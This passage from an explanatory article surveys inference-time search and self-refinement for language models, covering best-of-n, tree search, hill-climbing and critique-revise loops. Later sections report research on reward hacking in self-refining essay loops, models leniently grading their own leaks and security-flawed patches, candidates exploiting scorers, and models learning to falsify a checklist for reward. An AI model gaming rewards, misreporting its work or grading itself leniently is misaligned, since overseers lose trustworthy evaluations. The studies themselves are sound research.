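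A blockwise search can pass that mark with ordinary settings. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports upper bounds on the divergence for blocks of 16 tokens. The bound is 2.9 nats when the program keeps the better of two blocks, 9.4 for the best of four and 27.7 for the best of 16. Best-of-n on whole answers would need about three trillion draws to reach the last bound. The true divergence may be much smaller than these bounds.

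### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017, provides a clean measurement of what tree search adds to a fixed network. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered both the full program and its neural network alone in a tournament. The full program used tree search, with five seconds of thinking time per move, and earned an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone played the move to which it gave the highest probability, and earned 3,055.

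On this scale, a player with a 200-point advantage wins 75% of games. If the scale holds across a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against itself with search. Without search, the network was rated slightly below AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, it was rated above AlphaGo Master (4,858), which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

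AlphaGo Zero uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search without rollouts. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. The search follows the move with the highest sum of two terms. The first is the average of the win estimates found beyond that move. The second is a bonus that is proportional to the network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search visits it. After the search, the program favours the moves it visited most.

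This result is limited evidence about other systems for two reasons. First, the network learned during training to imitate the moves that search chose, so search had already made the network stronger before the tournament began. Second, Go suits tree search unusually well because a program can simulate its rules exactly and restore any position, and the network's win estimates came from 29 million games that each had a definite winner.

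### Language models with imperfect scorers

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that tree search works best when finished answers can be checked reliably, for example by running tests on a program. In mathematics and programming, researchers routinely report that methods based on Monte Carlo tree search gain 10–40% over greedy decoding, which builds one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step. On open-ended writing, the gains over strong baselines are usually small. When the scorer's ratings correlate only weakly with correctness, more search can lower accuracy.

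Beating a single answer is a weak test of tree search, because best-of-n does that too. Cinquin and colleagues compared tree search with best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the scorer was a process reward model, which rates individual reasoning steps.

| Method | What the program keeps as it goes | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 whole answers | All eight, scored at the end | 72.7% |
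| Beam search | Four partial answers | 71.9% |
| Greedy, 6 candidates per step | One partial answer | 71.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | A tree with visit records | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | Every partial answer not yet continued | 46.0% |

No tree method beat best-of-8, and the tree methods generated considerably more text. At least one of eight plain attempts was right 79.8% of the time, so good answers were usually available, but the scorer was weak. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with correctness near the end of a solution and only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank among the tree methods, which Cinquin and colleagues attribute to its using only the scores of finished solutions. They tested only one small generator and one scorer, so a better scorer might reverse the result.

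### Errors that build up with depth

Best-of-n scores each answer once, but a beam search over 30 steps scores partial answers 30 times and cannot recover a path that it wrongly rejects. If the scorer keeps at least one good path 95% of the time at each step, the chance that a good path survives is 60% after 10 steps and 21% after 30. Each selection also favours partial answers that the scorer overrates, an instance of Goodhart's law that gets worse as the number of candidates grows.

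In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured the damage. Their verifiers are learned scorers rather than definite procedures. One kind estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, and the other judges whether each step is correct. They ran beam search with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH. At each step, the program drew eight continuations for every path it had kept. They then compared the coverage of b finished solutions from the search with that of b plain attempts. The search generated roughly eight times as much text, so the comparison favoured it.

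When each method generated one solution per problem, search with the step-judging scorer solved over 20 percentage points more of GSM8K than plain sampling did. It had fallen behind by 16 solutions and was about five points worse at 32. On MATH, search with the outcome-predicting scorer lost its lead at four solutions and trailed plain sampling by about 20 points at 32.

Search did worst on the hardest problems, where people most need it. For DeepSeekMath with the outcome-predicting scorer and 32 solutions, search was 3.1 points behind on the easiest level of MATH and 23.9 points behind on the hardest. When the researchers left the hardest level out of the training data, the gap on those problems grew to 32.8 points. Drawing more candidates per step didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

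To find out why searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang finished each partial solution 4 or 16 times and checked whether any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the program had found at least one partial solution that could still succeed but had discarded every such solution. In the rest, the generator had not produced one.

They tried two remedies on individual selection steps. The first replaced the strict ranking with a random choice weighted by score, much like soft best-of-n. This raised the share of steps at which a workable path survived by 1.6 to 11.8 points. The second completed each partial solution once and used the score of the completed version, which gave gains of 1.7 to 6.0 points. Both results suggest that strict ranking relies too heavily on the scorer's early judgements.

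Without a proof checker or tests to pick the final answer, plain sampling would also need a fallible scorer to choose among its 32 attempts, so the gap could be smaller. The experiments did not include larger scorers or more training data.

### Going back when an action has already happened

Going back is easy when the partial answer is text, because the program only has to reuse an earlier version. It is harder when the steps are actions on a website or in a software system. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) applied tree search to browser actions and tested it on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated shopping, forum, software development and other sites. GPT-4o, now an old model, both proposed the actions and scored them. The success rate rose from 24.4% with a budget of five steps to 42.7% with 10 and 54.6% with 20. The three earlier tree-search systems in the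 comparison used the same model and scored between 19.2% and 37.2%. The best agent without tree search scored 53.0%, only 1.6 points below WebOperator's best result.

On a subset of 155 tasks, a version of the system that proposed one action at a time succeeded on 47.7%. Filtering out invalid actions and proposing several varied candidates raised this to 54.8%. Adding a plain tree search lowered it to 51.6%, and adding careful rules for selecting actions and going back to earlier points in the search raised it to 60.0%. The drop was five tasks and the final gain over 54.8% was eight, so chance could account for part of either. Still, going back helped in this test only once the program could do it reliably. About 40% of the full system's successes on WebArena involved going back at least once.

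WebOperator returns to an earlier page by repeating the recorded actions in a second browser tab. It compares each page with a stored snapshot and abandons the attempt if they differ. Replaying fails after an action that changes stored data, such as submitting an order or deleting a file, so the program then marks all earlier positions as invalid and makes the current page the new root of the tree. Such a search affects the outside world while it is still choosing what to do.

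The program tries to put off such actions and uses two checks to recognise them. Before a click, it looks at the button's type and label. This check is deliberately cautious, and only about 37% of the actions it flags actually change stored data. After the click, the program inspects the browser's network requests. This second check is more reliable, but by then the website has already received the request.

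## Improving one answer over many rounds against an outside check

Tree search builds an answer step by step. *Hill-climbing* starts with a complete answer and keeps improving it. The name pictures every possible answer as a point on a landscape, with its score as the height, and the search moves only to points that are no lower than the current one. With a language model as the generator, the loop has four steps:

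1. Store one complete answer and its score. This answer is the incumbent.
2. Show the incumbent to the generator and ask for one or more edited versions.
3. Score each edited version.
4. If the best one scores at least as high as the incumbent, make it the new incumbent. Otherwise keep the old one. Then return to step 2.

The loops in this section get their scores from a program that runs or checks the answer. The next section covers loops in which the model judges its own work, which raise other problems. The loops here differ from best-of-n mainly in having memory. The generator's weights stay fixed, and in the simplest version it sees only the best answer so far from earlier rounds, so all the progress is in a file that an engineer can open and read.

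Step 4 has several variants. The software-repair loop in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) replaces the incumbent only if the new patch scores strictly higher. Accepting ties, as in the list above, lets the search move among equally good answers, some of which may be easier to improve. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) uses the older names for two more variants. A (1+N) strategy picks the best of the parent and its N edits, which guarantees that the score never falls. A (1, N) strategy picks the best of the N edits, even if all of them are worse than the parent.

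### Ten improvements, each a one-in-a-hundred edit

Suppose ten separate changes would each make a program faster, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any one draw. If the chances are independent, a single draw contains all ten with probability (1/100)¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. At a million draws a second, the first success would take about three million years on average. A loop that keeps each change as it appears needs about 1,000 draws if the changes have to come in a fixed order, or 100 for each change. If they can come in any order, about 290 draws are enough, because at the start any of the ten would help.

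Sampling edits in batches wastes some of them but takes fewer rounds. The table assumes a fixed order and at most one improvement per round.

| Edits per round | Average rounds | Average edits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 64 | 21 | 1,350 |
| 512 | 10 | 5,150 |

Within a round, the np bound still holds, so selection makes no edit more than N times as likely as it is in a plain draw. Across rounds, the limits multiply, as they do in tree search. A chain of 14 accepted edits, each the best of 512, can be up to 512¹⁴, or about 10³⁸, times as likely as the same chain without selection, while the limit for best-of-n with the same number of draws is 7,168. The bound in each round also applies to the generator's probabilities given the current incumbent. A tester who samples only the original request doesn't measure those probabilities, and so can't use the np bound to vouch for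 the loop's final answer.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compared refinement with best-of-n in a small test on three grid puzzles. A language model wrote reward functions, programs that score a simulated agent while it learns. With the same training budget, refining one reward function over several rounds beat choosing the best of three functions on two of the puzzles, 97.6% to 92.3% and 86.7% to 60.1%. On the third, both methods reached 24.3%.

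### What the arithmetic assumes

The 1,000-draw estimate holds only if the score rises as the program gains more of the ten changes. If the scorer gives 1 to a program with all ten changes and 0 to everything else, a program with nine of them scores the same as a program with none, so the loop can't select it as an improvement. A proof checker that returns only pass or fail has this defect, while a suite of 200 tests can reward partial progress. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes suitable problems as "easy to evaluate" but typically "hard to solve". Its system, FunSearch, combined a frozen language model with a scoring program and improved on the best-known results for several mathematical problems, though it kept a population of programs rather than a single one, a method that a later section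 covers.

The estimate also assumes that the search never has to accept a worse answer to reach a better one. A *local peak* is an answer that no available edit improves, although better answers exist elsewhere. Suppose a faster design needs two changes, and either one alone slows the program down. The loop rejects each change separately, so it needs a single edit that contains both. If each change independently has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in an edit, the chance of getting both is 1 in 10,000. If the design needs five such changes, the chance is 1 in 10 billion. The loop can also lose good changes when an edit bundles them with a bad one, because it rejects the whole edit. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) tries to avoid this by recombining parts of different edits.

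When a score stops rising, its level can suggest why. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which evolved programs for visual puzzles, suggests that a low, flat score probably means the available operations can't express the solution, while a high, flat one may mean the search has reached a local peak. If the score is still rising, the search may only need more rounds. The search found four solutions after 22, 35, 50 and 80 rounds, and some tasks improved suddenly after several flat rounds, so stopping at the first stall can end a search too early.

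### Hill Sampling

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested how far the plain version of the loop can go. In each round, a frozen model independently writes N edits of the current program, and the loop runs and scores each one. The best edit replaces the current program if it scores at least as high as the best score so far. The method keeps no archive of old programs and has no explicit objective for variety, though it accepts ties to encourage some. The main setting used N = 512, and another used N = 64 with eight times as many rounds.

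They chose three mathematical problems and used a different open-weight model for each:

- *Circle packing*, with gpt-oss-20b: place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.
- *Sums and differences of sets*, with OLMo-3.1-32B: find a set of whole numbers that produces many different differences but few different sums.
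- *Erdős' minimum-overlap problem*, with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B: find a function with values between 0 and 1 whose worst overlap with a shifted copy of its complement is as small as possible.

The table gives the best run on each. AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's more elaborate system from 2025.

| Problem | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | Best earlier published result | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
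| Circles (higher is better) | 2.6359830849 | 2.6358627564 | 2.6359830774 | 14 | 4 h 33 min |
| Sets (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1.21 | 2 | 1 h 13 min |
| Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 0.380876 | 70 | 12 h |

The circle result was the best in any published paper, and it took 7,168 model outputs on eight Nvidia H100 processors. It beat the previous record by less than one part in 300 million. At about the same time, Göther Labs posted a higher result on the web, but the difference is only in the fifteenth decimal place, where rounding can decide whether two circles overlap. The result is interesting because such a simple loop with a fairly small model matched much more complicated systems.

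The winning program is itself a search procedure. It tries 128 starting arrangements, improves each with a standard numerical optimizer, and then makes small random adjustments. So the loop was selecting among programs that search, much as GPT-6 Astra wrote its own planners for ARC-AGI-3. This may be why raising the time limit for each program from 5 to 20 seconds produced a particularly large improvement.

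Beck and colleagues compared Hill Sampling with *repeated sampling*, which draws the same number of edits but always starts from the original program. On the circle problem, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. On the Erdős problem, repeated sampling did well on average, but its best run fell short of Hill Sampling's best. Each comparison used three runs per method, so small differences could be due to chance.

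They also tried updating the model's weights during the search, with a method called evolution strategies. Each round, the method makes 64 variants of the model by adding small random changes to its weights, scores the programs that each variant writes, and shifts the weights towards the changes that did well. On circles, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. The best score was highest with the learning rate at zero, where the variants are random and the model learns nothing. Even those variants did worse than ordinary sampling from the unchanged model, and adding weight updates to Hill Sampling didn't help on the Erdős problem.

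The loop uses only the best candidate, which helps explain the result. Suppose one generator always writes programs that score 0.90, while another usually scores 0.50 but has a 1 in 500 chance of scoring 0.95 on each draw. The second has a much lower average, but 512 draws from it have a 64% chance of producing a better program than any the first can write. Training that rewards a higher average score can remove the rare outputs that the search needs.

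This doesn't settle whether updating weights is worthwhile, because other methods that update weights aim directly at the maximum score. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning on a single problem, with an objective that strongly favours the highest scores. Their Erdős result, 0.380876, is the best earlier one in the table and cost about $500 per run. Hill Sampling reached 0.380882 when Beck and colleagues switched to gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model. Nobody has yet run the two methods on the same model with the same budget.

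Hill Sampling gained nothing on the sets problem, where every method's best run reached the same score, about 96% of AlphaEvolve's. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the starting program, which looked only at whole numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. They then ran gpt-oss-20b without a starting program but with a hint that good sets are sparse, and it reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score. This run changed the model, the hint and the starting point together, so it can't show which change mattered most.

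A starting program can also help. Removing it and the task-specific advice made results much worse on the Erdős problem but made no difference on circles. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues usually begin with an empty solution, because they worry that starting from the best known one may keep a model from trying a very different and better approach. Some candidates on the sets problem exploited the scoring programs, so these needed stronger checks, which a later section describes.

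### Settling on one idea

*Simulated annealing*, a standard remedy for local peaks in classical optimization, sometimes accepts a worse answer, with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, compared it with plain hill-climbing, using Claude Opus 4.6 to propose changes. On a task of writing rules to classify breast tumours, hill-climbing averaged 95.9% accuracy over three runs, while annealing averaged 94.1% with twice as many rounds. The test set had only 114 cases, so the gap is about two tumours, but annealing also didn't help on the other task where Li tried it.

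Li explains this by saying that a language model proposes mostly conventional solutions. In one task, two of three separate runs ended with identical values for all 16 settings. If the model tends to propose only solutions around one peak, annealing has no second peak to reach, and no rule for accepting edits would let the loop reach a higher peak outside that region.

Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, looked for signs of getting stuck in 161 runs on molecule design, network monitoring and code for graphics processors. They checked whether a run ended far short of a known better solution, whether its best candidates shared only a few design ideas, and whether its score stalled with at least 30% of the budget left. All three were true in 55.3% of the runs, and another 23.0% showed weaker signs. Most of the systems kept many candidates, so doing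 that does not by itself prevent the problem.

The narrowing is easy to miss because the candidates still look different. In the graphics code, the ten fastest programs in a run usually shared one computational approach even when their text varied a lot. New approaches tended to get little further work if their first version was slower than the current best program, and the approach human experts use almost always started slower. The link between a slow first version and little further work is a correlation, but one would expect it from a rule that compares the first draft of one idea with the fortieth draft of another. Telling the model about the experts' approach partway through a run improved 13 of 41 runs and worsened nine.

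Narrowing did no harm when the idea was good enough. On a small network problem where Ran and colleagues could check every possible answer, the systems' average errors were within about 5% of the smallest possible error.

### Correct feedback, poor revisions

Hill Sampling shows the generator the incumbent but not what is wrong with it. On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues tried adding a form of fault report, the output from running the program, and the results got worse. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models use fault reports that are complete and correct.

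Nineteen models attempted short writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count plus required words. After each failed draft, the program listed every remaining violation. For example, it might report that the draft had 212 words instead of 200 and lacked the word "harbour". The model then revised its draft, up to eight times. There were three kinds of task, with 480 cases each. The table gives the percentage of exact-length tasks that selected models had solved after each number of revisions.

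| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 16.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

The models' average success over the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. The strongest models almost always succeeded, so failure is mainly a problem for the others. A model's size is a poor guide to its success, since Llama 3.1 8B did far better on exact length than a Qwen model four times as large.

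Better first drafts don't explain the gaps between models. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B revised the same drafts, all written by GLM, Llama succeeded on 85.4% and GLM on 8.3%. Jiang and colleagues also held drafts fixed and varied how many words the model was told to add or remove. When the requested change was between removing 10 words and adding 20, one Qwen model typically left the length unchanged. Another removed too many words when told to cut and added too few when told to add.

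Failed runs often repeated earlier drafts. On exact-length tasks, 84.8% of failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one, character for character, and more than half ended with three identical drafts in a row. More rounds helped little. When Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, and 19 ran out of room for the conversation.

In this loop, the model always revises its latest draft, even if an earlier one was closer to the target. Hill-climbing would instead discard the worse draft and try again from the better one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing a given draft on each independent try. Its chance of at least one success is 34% in eight tries and 96% in 64, so a loop that tries many edits can succeed even if the model is poor at revising. Extra tries don't help if the model keeps writing the same draft.

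Deleting the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and its report can break the repetition. In selected runs that had begun to repeat, this raised the share of next drafts that were new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 points for GLM. Final success rose much less, by 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and by 5.0 points for GLM, to 8.3%. With other models and tasks, the deletion sometimes increased repetition.

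## Letting a model criticise and revise its own answers

The loops in the last section relied on a program that could run an answer or count its words. No such program can tell whether a cover letter is persuasive or a summary is fair. A common substitute is to ask the generator what is wrong with its own answer, then ask it to fix the faults:

1. Draft: the model answers the request.
2. Critique: the same model, under a different instruction, lists the draft's faults and sometimes gives it a score.
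3. Revise: the model rewrites the draft to deal with the critique.
4. Stop: the loop returns the latest draft if the critique finds nothing to fix or the rounds run out. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

Self-revision resembles hill-climbing, except that the same neural network both proposes the edits and scores them. The generator and the scorer therefore share blind spots. A model that wrongly treats two drugs as safe to combine will write that into its draft and probably find nothing wrong when it rereads it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback in natural language, calls this problem circularity and points out that a model cannot notice missing information if it never had that information.

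*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model grade its own answers to the GSM8K school mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. About 21% of its answers were right, but it passed 72% of them, so at least about 70% of the answers it passed were wrong. A loop that stopped as soon as the model passed an answer would usually stop on a mistake. Training the model to score well on its own grading raised the pass rate to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The loops in this section don't change the weights, but they also push towards answers that the model itself grades highly.

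### Self-Refine and Reflexion

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the loop its standard form. One model wrote the first draft, then criticised and revised it for at most four rounds. Each request for a revision included every earlier draft and critique. The model's instructions were to name a specific fault and propose a specific change in each critique. In one example, the draft program added the whole numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the critique recommended the formula N(N + 1)/2, and the revision used it.

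Unlike hill-climbing, the basic algorithm returns the last draft, even if an earlier one was better. On tasks with several criteria, such as inventing acronyms, Madaan and colleagues saw quality go up and down from draft to draft, and they used numerical scores to choose among the drafts.

The table gives their results for GPT-4, in percent. The measure differs from task to task, so figures can be compared only within a row.

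| Task | One draft | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Sentences that must include many given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

GPT-4 also judged the dialogue replies in place of people. Its preferences correlated fairly well with human ones (71%), but its judgments are weak evidence for the method, because the main risk is that the critic shares the generator's tastes, and the judge shares them too.

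Accuracy on mathematics problems barely improved because the critic rarely found an error. ChatGPT said everything looked good on 94% of the problems, although only 75% of its first answers were right, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, accuracy rose by more than five points.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to repeated attempts at a whole task. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and reads its last few notes before trying again. The method solved 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game and 91% of a set of Python programming problems, compared with 80% of the programming problems for GPT-4 alone.

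Reflexion often relied on something other than the model's own judgement to determine that an attempt had failed. For question answering, a program compared the answer with the correct one. In the household game, a hand-written rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. For programming, the system ran tests, though the model had written them. So the results show that a model can use feedback that it has failed, which is a different skill from detecting the failure.

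### The missing answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separated a model's ability to revise an answer from its ability to judge whether the answer needs revision. Some earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model reconsidered only its wrong answers and revision could not lower accuracy. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round of revision and 74.7% after two. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then to 89.0%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, one round cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%, perhaps because asking it to look for problems made the other options seem more attractive.

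Huang and colleagues also objected to the comparisons in earlier work. A critique-and-revise loop calls the model several times, so it should be compared with other methods that make the same number of calls. They tested a version in which several copies of a model debate an answer. With nine responses per problem on GSM8K, debate scored 83.0% and a simple majority vote scored 88.2%. They also wrote a clearer first instruction for the task of including many concepts in a sentence, where Self-Refine had made large gains. A single draft then scored 81.8%, and adding the self-correction loop lowered this to 75.1%. Much of the original gain had come from giving the model information in the critique step that could have been in the first prompt.

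Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no earlier work in which a prompted model successfully corrected its answers using its own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to it, such as those where the answer splits into parts that the model can check one by one. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback or large-scale training for it. They traced the failures more to the critique step than to the revision.

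### When a second look costs accuracy

Whether revision pays depends on how often the first answer was right. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it breaks. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − A) · R − A · H

Revision therefore helps only when A is below R/(R + H). A strong model can lose accuracy even if R is much higher than H, because it has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to break. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers (R) and broke 5.4% of its right ones (H). At those rates, revision helps only if the model's initial accuracy is below about 87%. Llama started at 89%, so it repaired 122 answers, broke 159 and lost about one percentage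 point.

The small Llama 3.1 8B shows the opposite case. Under Zhang's protocol, revision raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%. It corrected 381 wrong answers but changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, nearly a fifth of those it had initially got right.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. On BoolQ, all five wordings of the revision request lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least, and stronger encouragement to switch changed more right answers to wrong than wrong to right. Zhang also trained classifiers to predict, from the first answer alone, when revising would help. For one Qwen model on BoolQ, always revising cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only when the classifier predicted a benefit gave 86.0%. For another model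 on the causal test, using the classifier never improved accuracy, while always revising would have added almost 28 points. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory.

Whether self-correction helps depends as much on the task as on the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models with no outside feedback. One task was SAT, which asks for a true-or-false value for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Such values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from a difficult reasoning benchmark.

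| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Multiple choice, first answer | Multiple choice, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

On SAT, revision almost never made a right answer wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. So the general claim that models cannot correct themselves is too strong for current models. They can do it when an answer can be checked directly against the problem, but in those cases an engineer could often write a short checking program instead.

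Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that almost every new refinement system bases its critique on an outside signal, such as running the code or searching for documents. They rank signals by strength, from formal verifiers down to a model's unaided view of its own work, and conclude that stronger signals go with stronger reported improvements. In a study they describe of literary translation by nine models, refinement mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did much less for faithfulness to the original. Revision moved the text towards the refining model's own way of writing, regardless of the errors in the draft.

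### Essays that improved only for the judge

Researchers can easily measure the damage in mathematics, where an answer's correctness doesn't depend on the critic's opinion, but for open-ended writing they need human readers. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) hired human readers for *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. The study started from 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One instance of a model acted as judge, giving written feedback and scoring each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. A second instance of the same model acted as author and rewrote the essay. The loop ran for five rounds, once with GPT-3.5 in both roles and once with GPT-4.

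Three human raters, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, scored each essay with the same criteria. No rater saw two versions of the same essay. An *offline judge*, the same model with the same instructions, also scored each essay. It did not see the history, and its scores did not influence later drafts.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or dropped in the last few. This is reward hacking without any change to the model's weights, and neither the author nor the judge was told to inflate the scores.

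The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. It was the same model as the judge in the loop, so GPT-3.5's preferences in essays can't fully explain the higher scores, and something about taking part in the loop must have raised them. Pan and colleagues investigated by letting each role see either one or three earlier rounds. When author and judge saw the same number, there was a clear gap between the judge's scores and the human ones, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so sharing the history seems to matter more than its length. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model given the same text settle on the same misreading of the criteria.

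There were only 23 essays in each setting, so a gap that is no longer statistically significant may still exist. The experiment also never paired two different models. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still higher than the human ones, but the human scores rose in the later rounds, which suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now old. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with human raters on newer models.

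### Leniency towards one's own last message

Newer experiments do test one part of the explanation, the effect of the conversation on the judge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, to rate code and actions. They kept the item fixed and changed where it appeared. Either the user presented it in a new conversation, or the model rated it straight after producing it, in the same message or the next.

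The models were more lenient towards work from their own side of the conversation, especially bad work. When they rated their own repairs to real software in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch outscored a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they gave the rating in the next message after the patch and 89% when they gave it in the same message. In another setting, models were five times more likely to approve a patch with a security flaw, introduced by hidden instructions, when the patch came from their own side of the conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking it itself.

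Telling a model that it had written the item had little effect, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably help. Most of the bias came from where the text appeared in the conversation. The bias was also much weaker for work by other models, so a developer who tests a self-checking step on a fixed set of other people's code will overestimate how well the step works. In that kind of test, the 99% figure hardly changed.

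A fresh conversation is easy to start, but its benefit varies. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and had a model look for them. Reviews were graded by F1 score, which is high only if a reviewer finds many of the errors and raises few false alarms. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a review in the session that had produced the text and 21.7% for a second review in that same session. The difference between the first two could be chance. Khullar and colleagues found a larger effect, perhaps because a reviewer who only gives a score may have more room for leniency than one who must list errors.

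Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, added reviewers from other companies to check texts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, did no better than Claude reviewing itself. One run was discarded because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and the remaining Claude sessions lack the raw model output.

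### Reflecting until the model games the task

The judge in the essay experiment was lenient, but a loop can also go wrong when the score is exactly what its designers specified. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models tasks in which they could earn a high reward only by being dishonest. In the main task, the model had to make a checklist falsely report that it had completed some research. After each attempt, the model saw its reward and, if this was too low, reflected on how to do better before trying again, with its weights unchanged. The researchers counted the share of runs in which the model eventually gamed the task.

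GPT-4o-mini never did so in 10,000 separate single attempts, but with reflection it did so in 2% of runs. For the other models, the share rose from close to zero to as much as 97%, and the more capable models needed fewer rounds.

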